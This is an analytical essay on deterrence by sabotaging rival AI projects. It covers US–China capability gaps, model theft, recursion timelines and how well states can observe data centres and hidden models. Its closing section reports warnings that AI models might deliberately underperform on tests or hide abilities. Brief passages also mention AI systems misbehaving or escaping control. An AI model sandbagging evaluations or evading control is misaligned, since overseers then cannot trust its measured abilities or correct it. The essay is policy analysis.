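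Some figures describe the gap in scores and can't easily be turned into months. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the Chinese shortfall on top benchmarks fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June. A percentage like this can shrink because the follower has improved or because a test has become too easy to separate the best models. On CAISI's more informative scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance of success to about 91%.

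Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open models have been, on average, four months and 8 index points behind the best closed ones. In its analysis of the frontier, it also reports that reasoning models have advanced by 14 points a year. At that rate, four months would amount to less than five points. Either the frontier moved faster in 2026, or the two averages don't match well because the frontier moves in jumps when companies release new models.

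The size of the measured lead also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, sometimes without meaning to, so the private tests are probably more accurate. An index that relies heavily on public tests will tend to understate the lead.

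A country whose AI models are three months behind overall could be much further behind in hacking, the skill it would need to sabotage a data centre or protect its own. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI's estimate for hacking was less certain than its other estimates because it relied on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

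All of these figures come from models that the testers could use. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a recursion would presumably begin with one of those. If the lead is still roughly three months, a recursion that sped up progress tenfold would turn it into 30 months of ordinary progress. At Epoch AI's rate for reasoning models, that is 35 points, more than twice the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 and its GPT-5.2 of December 2025.

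### What distillation does to the gap

China may stay close partly through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples, which they can reuse without paying for the answers again.

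Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and it doesn't remove the need for advanced chips. People disagree about how much of the Chinese catch-up it explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. He also cites Moonshot's statement that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. This is good evidence that Chinese models don't depend wholly on American ones, though Moonshot has an obvious interest in claiming originality, and developers could still use answers collected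 before the defences were strengthened in the autumn.

In the worked example, distillation shortens the time lead for as long as the leader sells access to its best models, but it can't take the follower past the leader. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying heavily on it could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A leader that had begun a recursion would have strong reasons to keep its newest systems to itself, and the follower would then have nothing new to copy. Today's lag of about three months may therefore understate how far behind China would be if it had to continue alone.

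Distillation can still transfer useful military skills to a country that never catches up. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Hacking may be an exception. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 is weak at it. That would make sense if American models refuse to demonstrate the most dangerous techniques, because a model can't learn those techniques from outputs that leave them out.

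### Whether superior AI overturns nuclear deterrence

A leader that opened a gap of several years might still face a rival with nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks those weapons would protect the rival even from a superintelligent opponent. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. The United States already has a vastly richer economy and far stronger forces, but it still can't depose North Korea's government. Fearon sees no reason why an AI-driven boom should change that.

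To escape this position, the leader would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or build a nearly perfect defence against them. The attack would have to hit submarines, missile trucks, aircraft and hidden stores at the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together. Even if an attacker had a 99.9% chance of destroying each of 300 launchers, and the attempts were independent, it would destroy all 300 only about 74% of the time. It also couldn't be sure of the 99.9% figure, because it could never test the plan on the real target.

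A defender has plenty of ways to make both tasks harder, and most of them don't require advanced AI. It can build decoys, cut command systems off from outside networks, and use missiles that change course unpredictably. If missile defences became too good, it could send nuclear torpedoes into harbours or smuggle small bombs into the other country in advance. (Fearon notes that smugglers get large quantities of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them.)

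He admits that an AI able to brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders would defeat these precautions, and he has no answer to that. He objects that people can't have a useful discussion about policy if they may attribute any power at all to superintelligence. That is fair, but it won't reassure a government whose main fear is a method nobody has thought of yet.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, largely agree with Fearon. In an interview with Rodriguez, Winter-Levy said submarines are so hard to find because radar barely works in seawater, the oceans are enormous and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided. A defender could also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. A single submarine that escaped could carry as many as 200 warheads. Both think AI could help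 more against missiles on trucks, because American satellites and other sensors probably already collect more data than human analysts can go through.

Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI gives the leader new military advantages faster than its rivals can adapt. If it does, the rivals could be vulnerable until they catch up. For this danger, the time lead may matter more than the capability gap. Suppose that in month six of the worked example, the leader designs a network of sensors to track submarines across whole oceans and needs two years to build it. The follower's AI reaches the same level in month 12. The follower then has 18 months to prepare countermeasures before the network is ready, and the ships laying the sensors would be easy to spot.

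Software advances could give a rival much less warning. If better AI suddenly found mobile launchers in data the leader was already collecting, the rival might never learn that its missiles had become vulnerable. The most worrying case is therefore a fast takeoff whose first military gains come in intelligence analysis or hacking, which require no new factories. Even then, as Winter-Levy says, a president would have to risk the country on an untested claim that the AI had found every weapon. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, and its technical superiority didn't bring victory in Vietnam or Afghanistan.

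A different objection is that the leader may never gain a large advantage all at once. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. Discoveries need validation, and factories need time to make new products, so many gains would take years to become power. He thinks MAIM is designed for a sudden leap that is unlikely to happen, and instead proposes a strategy based on restraint and resilience.

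Progress in small steps can still widen a gap. The worked example has no sudden jumps, yet the gap grows from six months to five years. Mazarr's point about unevenness is stronger, because a disarming attack needs several different capabilities at once. An AI that was brilliant at reading satellite images but only moderately good at finding submarines would leave its owner exposed to retaliation. A recursion might also shorten delays in research while leaving those in construction and testing nearly as long as before.

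Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival much better than its other interests. Fearon accepts that the first country to exploit advanced AI on the battlefield might seize territory that its rival wouldn't risk a nuclear war to defend. He gives the example of China using better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A follower could lose a good deal this way without facing conquest. The original argument for MAIM assumes that the follower's existence is at stake. It is less clear that the follower would bomb data centres to prevent these smaller losses.

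### When belief in an advantage is enough

A government that expects to be conquered may attack even if conquest was never possible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that stability depends less on the actual effects of reaching advanced AI than on what leaders believe about them. He cites Japan, which went into a disastrous war in 1941 because its position seemed desperate. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same way if they thought they were about to lose the AI race decisively. But they might also be content to let the Americans get there first and then copy the technology, in which case attacking would make no sense.

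Patell and Guest agree that a perceived threat could provoke a preventive attack, although they doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible. To feel threatened with destruction, a rival would have to believe that AI can give such an advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it against that rival. A government that gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the danger at one in eight. Whether that is high enough to justify risking a nuclear war depends on how its leaders weigh the loss of their country against the war. A rival that expected to catch up soon would have another reason to wait.

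Mazarr concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. He reports that Chinese experts don't see China approaching a moment of profound disadvantage, and that they tend to view the race as gradual and to think the spread and use of AI matter as much as having the best model. But beliefs can be wrong in either direction. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power.

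MAIM's threat is credible only if the leader thinks that rivals believe in a decisive advantage, so it could work even if Fearon is right. For the same reason, a frightened government might attack a project that was never going to threaten its survival. Mueller advises whichever country is ahead not to oversell what AI will do for its military. He doubts that Washington could do this, because companies and individuals who want to attract investment shape expectations much more than the government does. The head of one of those companies made the remark about a "durable advantage" that Hendrycks and Khoja quote.

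## Scenarios in which a lead of months decides the outcome

In a January 2025 essay defending export controls on AI chips, Amodei raised the possibility that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage. His remark sounds less cautious when Hendrycks and Khoja quote it. He didn't say how long the lead would have to be, or what a rival might do in the meantime.

Two longer works fill in those details. Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) urged the United States to win the race. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company and its Chinese rival race to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of governments and companies. They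 meant the scenario as a prediction, not advice, and considered 2027 the most likely year for such events, though their median dates were somewhat later.

| Work | Lead when research speeds up | Length of the fast phase | What the rival knows | Theft or sabotage | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | About six months over China | About a year | Spies report on the leader's new model early on | China steals the model; American cyberattacks on China's project do little damage | The lead shrinks to about two months and both sides carry on |
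| Aschenbrenner | Depends on how well American companies guard their secrets | A year or less | Potentially a great deal, because security is weak | He expects theft unless security improves | Theft at the wrong moment would wipe out the lead |
| Amodei's remark | "Temporary" | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | The lead may become durable |
| The MAIM papers | Months could be enough | Months to years | What spies find, and later what inspectors find | Rivals sabotage the leader, gently at first | The project fails, or nobody starts it |

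### Why the follower steals

The scenarios and the MAIM papers are fairly close on timing, but they differ about what a rival does with the information it gathers. Under MAIM, the follower watches the leader's project and disables it. In *AI 2027*, the follower steals the leader's model, and the leader retaliates by attacking the follower's data centres. The leader's attack is closer to Bostrom's suggestion that a leader might sabotage its competitors than to MAIM.

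A follower has good reasons to prefer theft to sabotage. A stolen model moves the follower forward and is less likely to start a war, whereas sabotage only stops the leader for a while. The same spies and hackers can often do either job. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for theft, since their sample escalation ladder puts stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the same step as covertly degrading a training run. But successful theft adds a project near the frontier, while successful sabotage removes one.

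Aschenbrenner's greatest worry was that China would steal an AI capable of automating research just as the United States was about to begin an intelligence explosion. China could then start its own, even if it had been far behind. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, has a similar concern. He thinks companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Otherwise, China could steal the AI partway through the explosion, and American companies could no longer risk slowing down if their own systems began to misbehave.

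In these accounts, theft removes the follower's main reason for attacking, which is the fear of being left behind. It also removes the lead time that a careful leader could have spent on safety. A government that feared losing control of AI more than foreign domination would therefore want sabotage to succeed and theft to fail. Leaving projects open to attack, as the paper advises, makes both sabotage and theft easier.

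In *AI 2027*, the failure of the American cyberattacks depends on the assumption that China gathers its chips at one huge site, isolated from outside networks, before the attacks begin. The site holds about 10% of the world's computing power for AI, so it would also be an obvious target for missiles. The scenario shows how sabotage could fail, but it isn't evidence that sabotage would fail.

The exercises provide slightly better evidence. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay on MAIM, found that players in the *AI 2027* and *Superintelligence Rising* exercises commonly sabotaged each other in secret. This slowed both sides, but he had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He admits the sample is small. Players also know they are in a game about an AI race, which may make them less willing to end it.

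Sabotage would be harder still in a later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, where two other American companies are only one month behind the leader going into 2027 and China's best company is more than six months behind. China has spies in all three American companies, knows what the leading model can do, and steals its weights without much subtlety. If it had disabled the leader's data centres instead, it would have gained about a month before the next American company reached the same point. To protect itself by sabotage, China would have to hit all three companies, which would be hard to present as a limited action against one reckless project.

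### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. If that continued, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to the middle of 2029, rather than a single year. Rivals would then have more time both before the fast phase began and during it. By July, more data had raised the estimate to about 75%.

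In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Coding counts as automated when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates only slightly.

The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a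 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. A state that had planned its espionage and cyberweapons around the summer forecast would have learned in November that it might have a year less than it thought.

The group also expects that China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the weights. The method would help China more slowly than the weights would, because China would still need the chips and time to train the model.

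### How long a recursion would take

Estimates of the time from automated research to superintelligence range from minutes to decades, partly because people start the clock at different points.

The shortest scenario is Bostrom's fast takeoff, which Jason Ross Arnold quotes in AI Frontiers as taking "minutes, hours, or days". It is a category rather than a calculated result, and Bostrom's own illustrative equation gives a slower takeoff. That curve reaches infinity 18 months after the crossover to self-improvement. The first tenfold increase takes about 15 and a half months, the second a little over two months, and the third about a week.

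So people who say a recursion takes more than a year and people who say it takes days can both be describing the same curve. A rival that recognised the crossover would have over a year to respond. One that noticed only when the leader's AI had become a hundred times as capable would have about eight days before the equation broke down. Real growth would hit some limit, but in any accelerating process, a late warning leaves much less time to respond than an early one.

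Hendrycks and Khoja attribute a shorter estimate, days to weeks, to Abecassis, though his written argument is less specific. He notes that some people find it plausible that a recursion could move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. He also worries that acceptable and dangerous uses of the same system are close together. No one would bomb a company for having AI that writes software on its own, but the company might need only to redirect that AI to AI research. Much of the preparation for a recursion would then look like ordinary business, and the remaining step could be short even if the whole process had taken years.

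Hendrycks and Khoja give a figure of months to years, which they consider plenty of time, though they don't derive it themselves. As a fallback, they suggest that inspections could help states enforce earlier red lines if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as one. This would work only if the inspections were already in place, and states would have to threaten force over activities further removed from any danger.

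Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, tries to work out whether the process would speed up at all. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three links:

1. Better AI supplies more research labour.
2. More labour adds to the total research effort, which also depends on chips for running experiments.
3. More research effort produces better AI.

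If the three links together are strong enough, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, even with a fixed stock of chips. If any link is too weak, automation gives only a one-time increase in speed. Davidson thinks the second link may be too weak, because a company with a million AI researchers would still have to queue their experiments on the same chips. He finds it plausible that this would limit progress to several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scale, so researchers couldn't find them until someone built a bigger computer.

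Davidson doesn't estimate how long this would last in that essay, and he thinks the outcome could still go either way. But Lifland and colleagues report that a simple model of his puts superintelligence about a year after November 2026 if a self-sustaining software explosion happens. Full automation of research would have to come first, some time in 2027, so the recursive self-improvement itself would last less than a year.

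Sceptics often talk in decades, but usually about when AI could take over human work rather than how fast it would improve afterwards. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, as Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. If AI began improving itself then, progress could still be fast. Erdil's doubts about speed concern what he and others call a software-only singularity, where AI keeps finding much more efficient ways to use the same chips and data. He describes it as something like ten years of progress in six months, and puts the chance of it within three years at 10% to 20%. Without it, progress after automation would depend much more on building chip factories and power stations, and superintelligence could well take decades.

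### Evidence from late 2026

In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and had been given access to Anthropic's internal evidence, estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times that rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive forecast from three months earlier, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4%. The speedup was also five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

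Readers can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain quite uncertain.

Davidson takes the result as strong evidence that full automation is near and moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards. Over the period, AI capabilities rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and research labour increased by more than he would have expected from that. This suggests that the first step in his feedback loop, in which better AI adds research labour, is much stronger than he had thought. The pace of progress also doubled without faster growth in training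 compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. But the result can't show whether chips would limit progress at five or ten times the old pace.

The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help with research caused the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, he points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to explain it. The likely cause then was large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's models show a single similar break in late 2025, so perhaps the same method took effect there later. If he is right, Anthropic's doubling is a one-time gain and weak evidence about whether AI can keep speeding up its own development. Davidson replies to this kind of doubt that faster progress needs some explanation, so anyone who attributes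 less of it to AI labour should believe that AI has become easier to improve. That is reasonable, but an easy gain from one new method may not be followed by another.

OpenAI's data raise a similar problem. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the number of options a model is effectively choosing between at each step fell by about 2% a year before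 the break and 14% a year after it.

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary cause for this apparent start of a recursion. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In early 2026 it fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and used chips it already had for several larger training runs. The improvement would then look sudden only because it was overdue, and the pace should drop once OpenAI has caught up with where it would have been. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks anyone proposing a more dramatic explanation should rule it out first.

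Measures of what finished models can do don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note of 5 December that tries to explain why. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output, the extra text they can write while working on a problem. METR says the note is informal and has had less review than its usual reports. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's own loss curve the day before and cautioned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. Loss could therefore fall quickly while useful abilities grew steadily, or the reverse.

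Whether a rival government saw cause for alarm would depend on which measure it used. Public capability indices would have shown it ordinary progress at OpenAI in 2026, but if it had somehow obtained the loss figures that summer, it would have seen a sevenfold acceleration.

Experts also disagree. In the debate that Patel hosted in late November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought even a 20% chance justified serious planning. Kokotajlo thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027.

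### The range in which sabotage could deter

Deterrence by sabotage can work only between the extremes of these estimates, where a lead becomes dangerous slowly enough for a rival to notice it and stop it. Rivals have little reason to attack if leads stay small throughout, and if a lead widens within weeks, they have a strong reason to attack but no time to do it.

The lead model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how wide that range is. Suppose the time lead is three months, about the current one, and a government would regard two years of ordinary progress as a dangerous gap. (The threshold is arbitrary, but others give the same pattern.) With a fivefold speedup, the gap peaks at 15 months and never becomes dangerous. The gap takes three months to reach two years with an eightfold speedup, ten weeks with a tenfold one, about five weeks with a twentyfold one (the case Erdil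 describes), and 13 days with a fiftyfold one.

If the leader is three months ahead and both recursions run equally fast, the gap can become dangerous only in the first three months of the leader's recursion. This severely limits MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja allow "months to years" for reaching superintelligence, but under these assumptions a rival can't use all of that time to respond, because the leader may be dangerously far ahead long before it finishes.

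A shortage of chips would widen the range. Suppose the leader speeds up fivefold, but the follower, with fewer chips, only doubles its pace. The gap is 15 months when the follower's recursion begins and grows by three months every month after that, reaching two years in month six. The follower would have twice as long to respond, and could see that it was falling further behind even with its own research automated. Export controls on chips may therefore make it more likely that a follower falls behind slowly and visibly, which is when sabotage is most tempting.

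A longer initial lead, by contrast, shortens the time it takes for the gap to reach two years. With a 12-month lead and a tenfold speedup, this takes about 40 days, because the gap is already one year at the start. Anthropic hopes that democracies will gain a "commanding lead" over China by 2028 and avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race". By the logic of MAIM, building such a lead is itself destabilising, because a follower that expects to have only weeks to act once a recursion starts has reason to attack before the recursion begins.

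MAIM's advocates fear that AI leads could become large. Hendrycks and colleagues think that even if recursive self-improvement falls short of an intelligence explosion, it could put the first country ahead for years or indefinitely. They compare a nation with sole control of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a lead of months could grow into an overwhelming one. They assume that rivals will still be able to sabotage the leader's project while the lead is growing. Rivals don't need to be close behind in AI to do this. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia, whose domestic AI programme is weak, as a country that might go to war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the best models. Russia has the spies, hackers and missiles that a maiming attack requires. However, a large enough AI lead could make the leader's networks much harder to enter,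 and so make its project harder to sabotage.

Most of the other writers think the world falls outside the range. Wildeford and Delaney expect the gap to stay small, and Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many steps, with no single leap to prevent. Arnold and Abecassis take seriously the possibility that the leader would succeed before anyone could respond. Erdil's view also implies that leads will probably stay manageable for the next few years, although he gives a 10% to 20% chance to a change so fast that a follower would have only weeks. The timing in *AI 2027* falls inside the range, since its fast phase lasts about a year and the follower knows about it early, but in that scenario the follower has a stolen model and keeps racing.

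Davidson's compute-limited case is perhaps the most favourable for MAIM. If chips limited the speedup to several times the old pace, a recursion would last long enough for rivals to respond, and the gap would keep widening for a follower with fewer chips. The twofold speedup measured at Anthropic is well short of that. Doubling the leader's pace would turn a three-month lead into a gap of only six months, which no government is likely to risk a war over. But this speedup came before AI had fully automated research, so if a government treats full automation as its red line, much of the widening may already have happened by the time a rival crosses it.

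## What a rival can see of another country's AI progress

A company could go from mostly automated to fully automated AI research without putting up a building or releasing a product, so a rival government that had made full automation its red line would need other signs that the line had been crossed. How much a government can observe varies a lot with what it wants to know. It may be interested in a project's inputs (chips, power and buildings), its activity (what the computers are doing), its capability (what its newest model can do) or its intent. Inputs are by far the easiest to observe, but the red line that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, an intelligence recursion, is an activity.

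### Chips, power and buildings

The largest AI data centres are easy to spot. Epoch AI keeps a public database of them, using commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish such a site from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts count and measure the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove. From that they estimate how much power its computers use, and then roughly how many chips it holds. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

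The research institute that runs the database estimates that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. An intelligence agency with its own satellites should do better. But most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where local governments often put permits online. Chinese analysts can read those permits, while Americans studying China will usually find fewer such documents.

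Satellite images can also be used to check what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the construction of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. The developer first promised to have the site running by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase alone. A rival that relied on the announcements would have thought the site was over a year closer to opening than it was.

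A data centre's size mostly determines whether a state could hide it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) work out how a facility's outward signs weaken as it gets smaller. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What an analyst would see from above |
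|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Far more cooling than a building of that size normally needs |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Something like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A 12-metre container with nothing distinctive about it |

A program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten admit their 10,000-chip limit rests on this one analysis. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. They can't rule out that a determined state could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

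A state could try to hide a site of that size under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train models on 100,000 H100-equivalents there, but would struggle with the hands-on repairs that large training runs constantly need. Satellite images would probably reveal the construction, but the finished site would be much harder to find. Repairs would be far easier in a mine, and the state could pass off the digging as ordinary mining. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that building underground can take three to five times as long as on the surface, which gives a rival more time to notice.

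A hidden site of 100,000 chips would be half the size of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had 200,000 in 2025. It would also fall further behind each year, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That growth offers some comfort to a rival that worries about being overtaken, because a small hidden project would have trouble outrunning the visible ones. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability. This matters more to a rival that mainly fears an AI escaping control, since a secret project could be dangerous without being ahead.

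A rival can use records to trace AI chips from the factory, but the records have gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Smuggling makes China's share especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power.

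Other estimates are more reassuring. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* infers from Chinese users' apparent computing needs that the country has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That is close to a separate estimate based on supply, though the article concedes that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. But a national total may be the wrong thing to measure. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the important question is whether China can concentrate enough chips in one company to match the best American one. That is much harder to observe, because even when analysts know everything else about a data center, they often don't know which AI company is renting it or how much of it that company uses.

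Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips if they worked together, using sales records and inspectors. The other 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million. A rival working alone, without the seller's records, would presumably miss many more.

### What the computers are doing

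Satellite images reveal much less about a data centre once it is built. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the visible signs of activity may then be only cars in the car park. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that infrared images might at least show that the building is in use, because chips that run and are cooled around the clock may keep its temperature within a narrow range all day. According to the same study, satellites probably cannot distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

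Even a confirmed AI data centre might be used to answer customers' questions, train a new model or run thousands of automated researchers. The first and last uses look especially alike, since both involve existing models writing text and code. A company could start a recursion by moving chips from its customers to its own research, and the building would look much the same. Barnett and Scher list as an open question whether training runs could be detected by monitoring the local power grid. If so, a rival might notice the training of each successor model but still not know whether people or AIs had designed it. They add that a rival could have great difficulty getting any early warning if a dangerous ability required only a little extra training of an existing model.

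The rival could not rely on new products or lost jobs to reveal the project either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that a developer could delay the effects on wider society by using its AI only internally, for instance for AI research. The rival would then have to detect a change inside a company whose sales and public models had stayed the same.

According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The public learned of it when OpenAI published the solution on 8 September. So a company can put that many agents on a research problem for nearly four days without the public noticing. Hendrycks and colleagues also imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher in their description of a recursion. A foreign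 intelligence service might still have known about OpenAI's work, and would be unlikely to have announced it. A recursion would also probably last months, with many more chances for somebody to leak it.

### Unreleased models as hidden leads

Anybody can test a released model, and most measurements of China's lag rely on such tests. For unreleased models, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose or what spies discover. In autumn 2026 it became clear that the leading companies had models well beyond those they were selling. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic said that on 16 October an internal version of Claude had found the core of a new method for a central problem in logic, with no human input. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) describes four papers presenting an internal Claude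 model's findings on a type of cryptography meant to resist quantum computers.

Companies have kept some results secret, as well as some models. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies said they had restricted access to certain findings about cryptographic weaknesses. A rival government therefore knows that these findings exist but not what they are, and it might reasonably worry about them more than if it could read them.

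A developer can have a powerful model for months before the public can use it. Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and launched a model of the same class for general use about two months later, on 9 June. Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before April, and a company that wanted secrecy would not have announced it at all. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers the possibility that an equally powerful Chinese model would stay inside laboratories and ministries, with outsiders hearing only rumours.

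Two months of hidden progress make a large difference when the public lead is about three months. The true American lead is five months if only American companies are two months ahead of their own releases, and one month if only Chinese companies are. If recursion is ten times as fast as ordinary progress, the resulting capability gap would be 10 to 50 months of ordinary progress, and a government could not tell from public tests where in that range it fell.

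Getting hold of the model would help a rival judge its abilities, but not with certainty. Barnett and Scher warn that developers, or the models themselves, might deliberately do badly on tests, and that a developer could lock certain abilities behind a password. Testers also have no general method for showing the most that a model could do. Abecassis adds that developers can't predict how good their own next model will be at finding software flaws, and that they often improve a model greatly after its main training. A spy who copied a company's internal test results might learn only what the company knew, which could be too little to predict a breakthrough.

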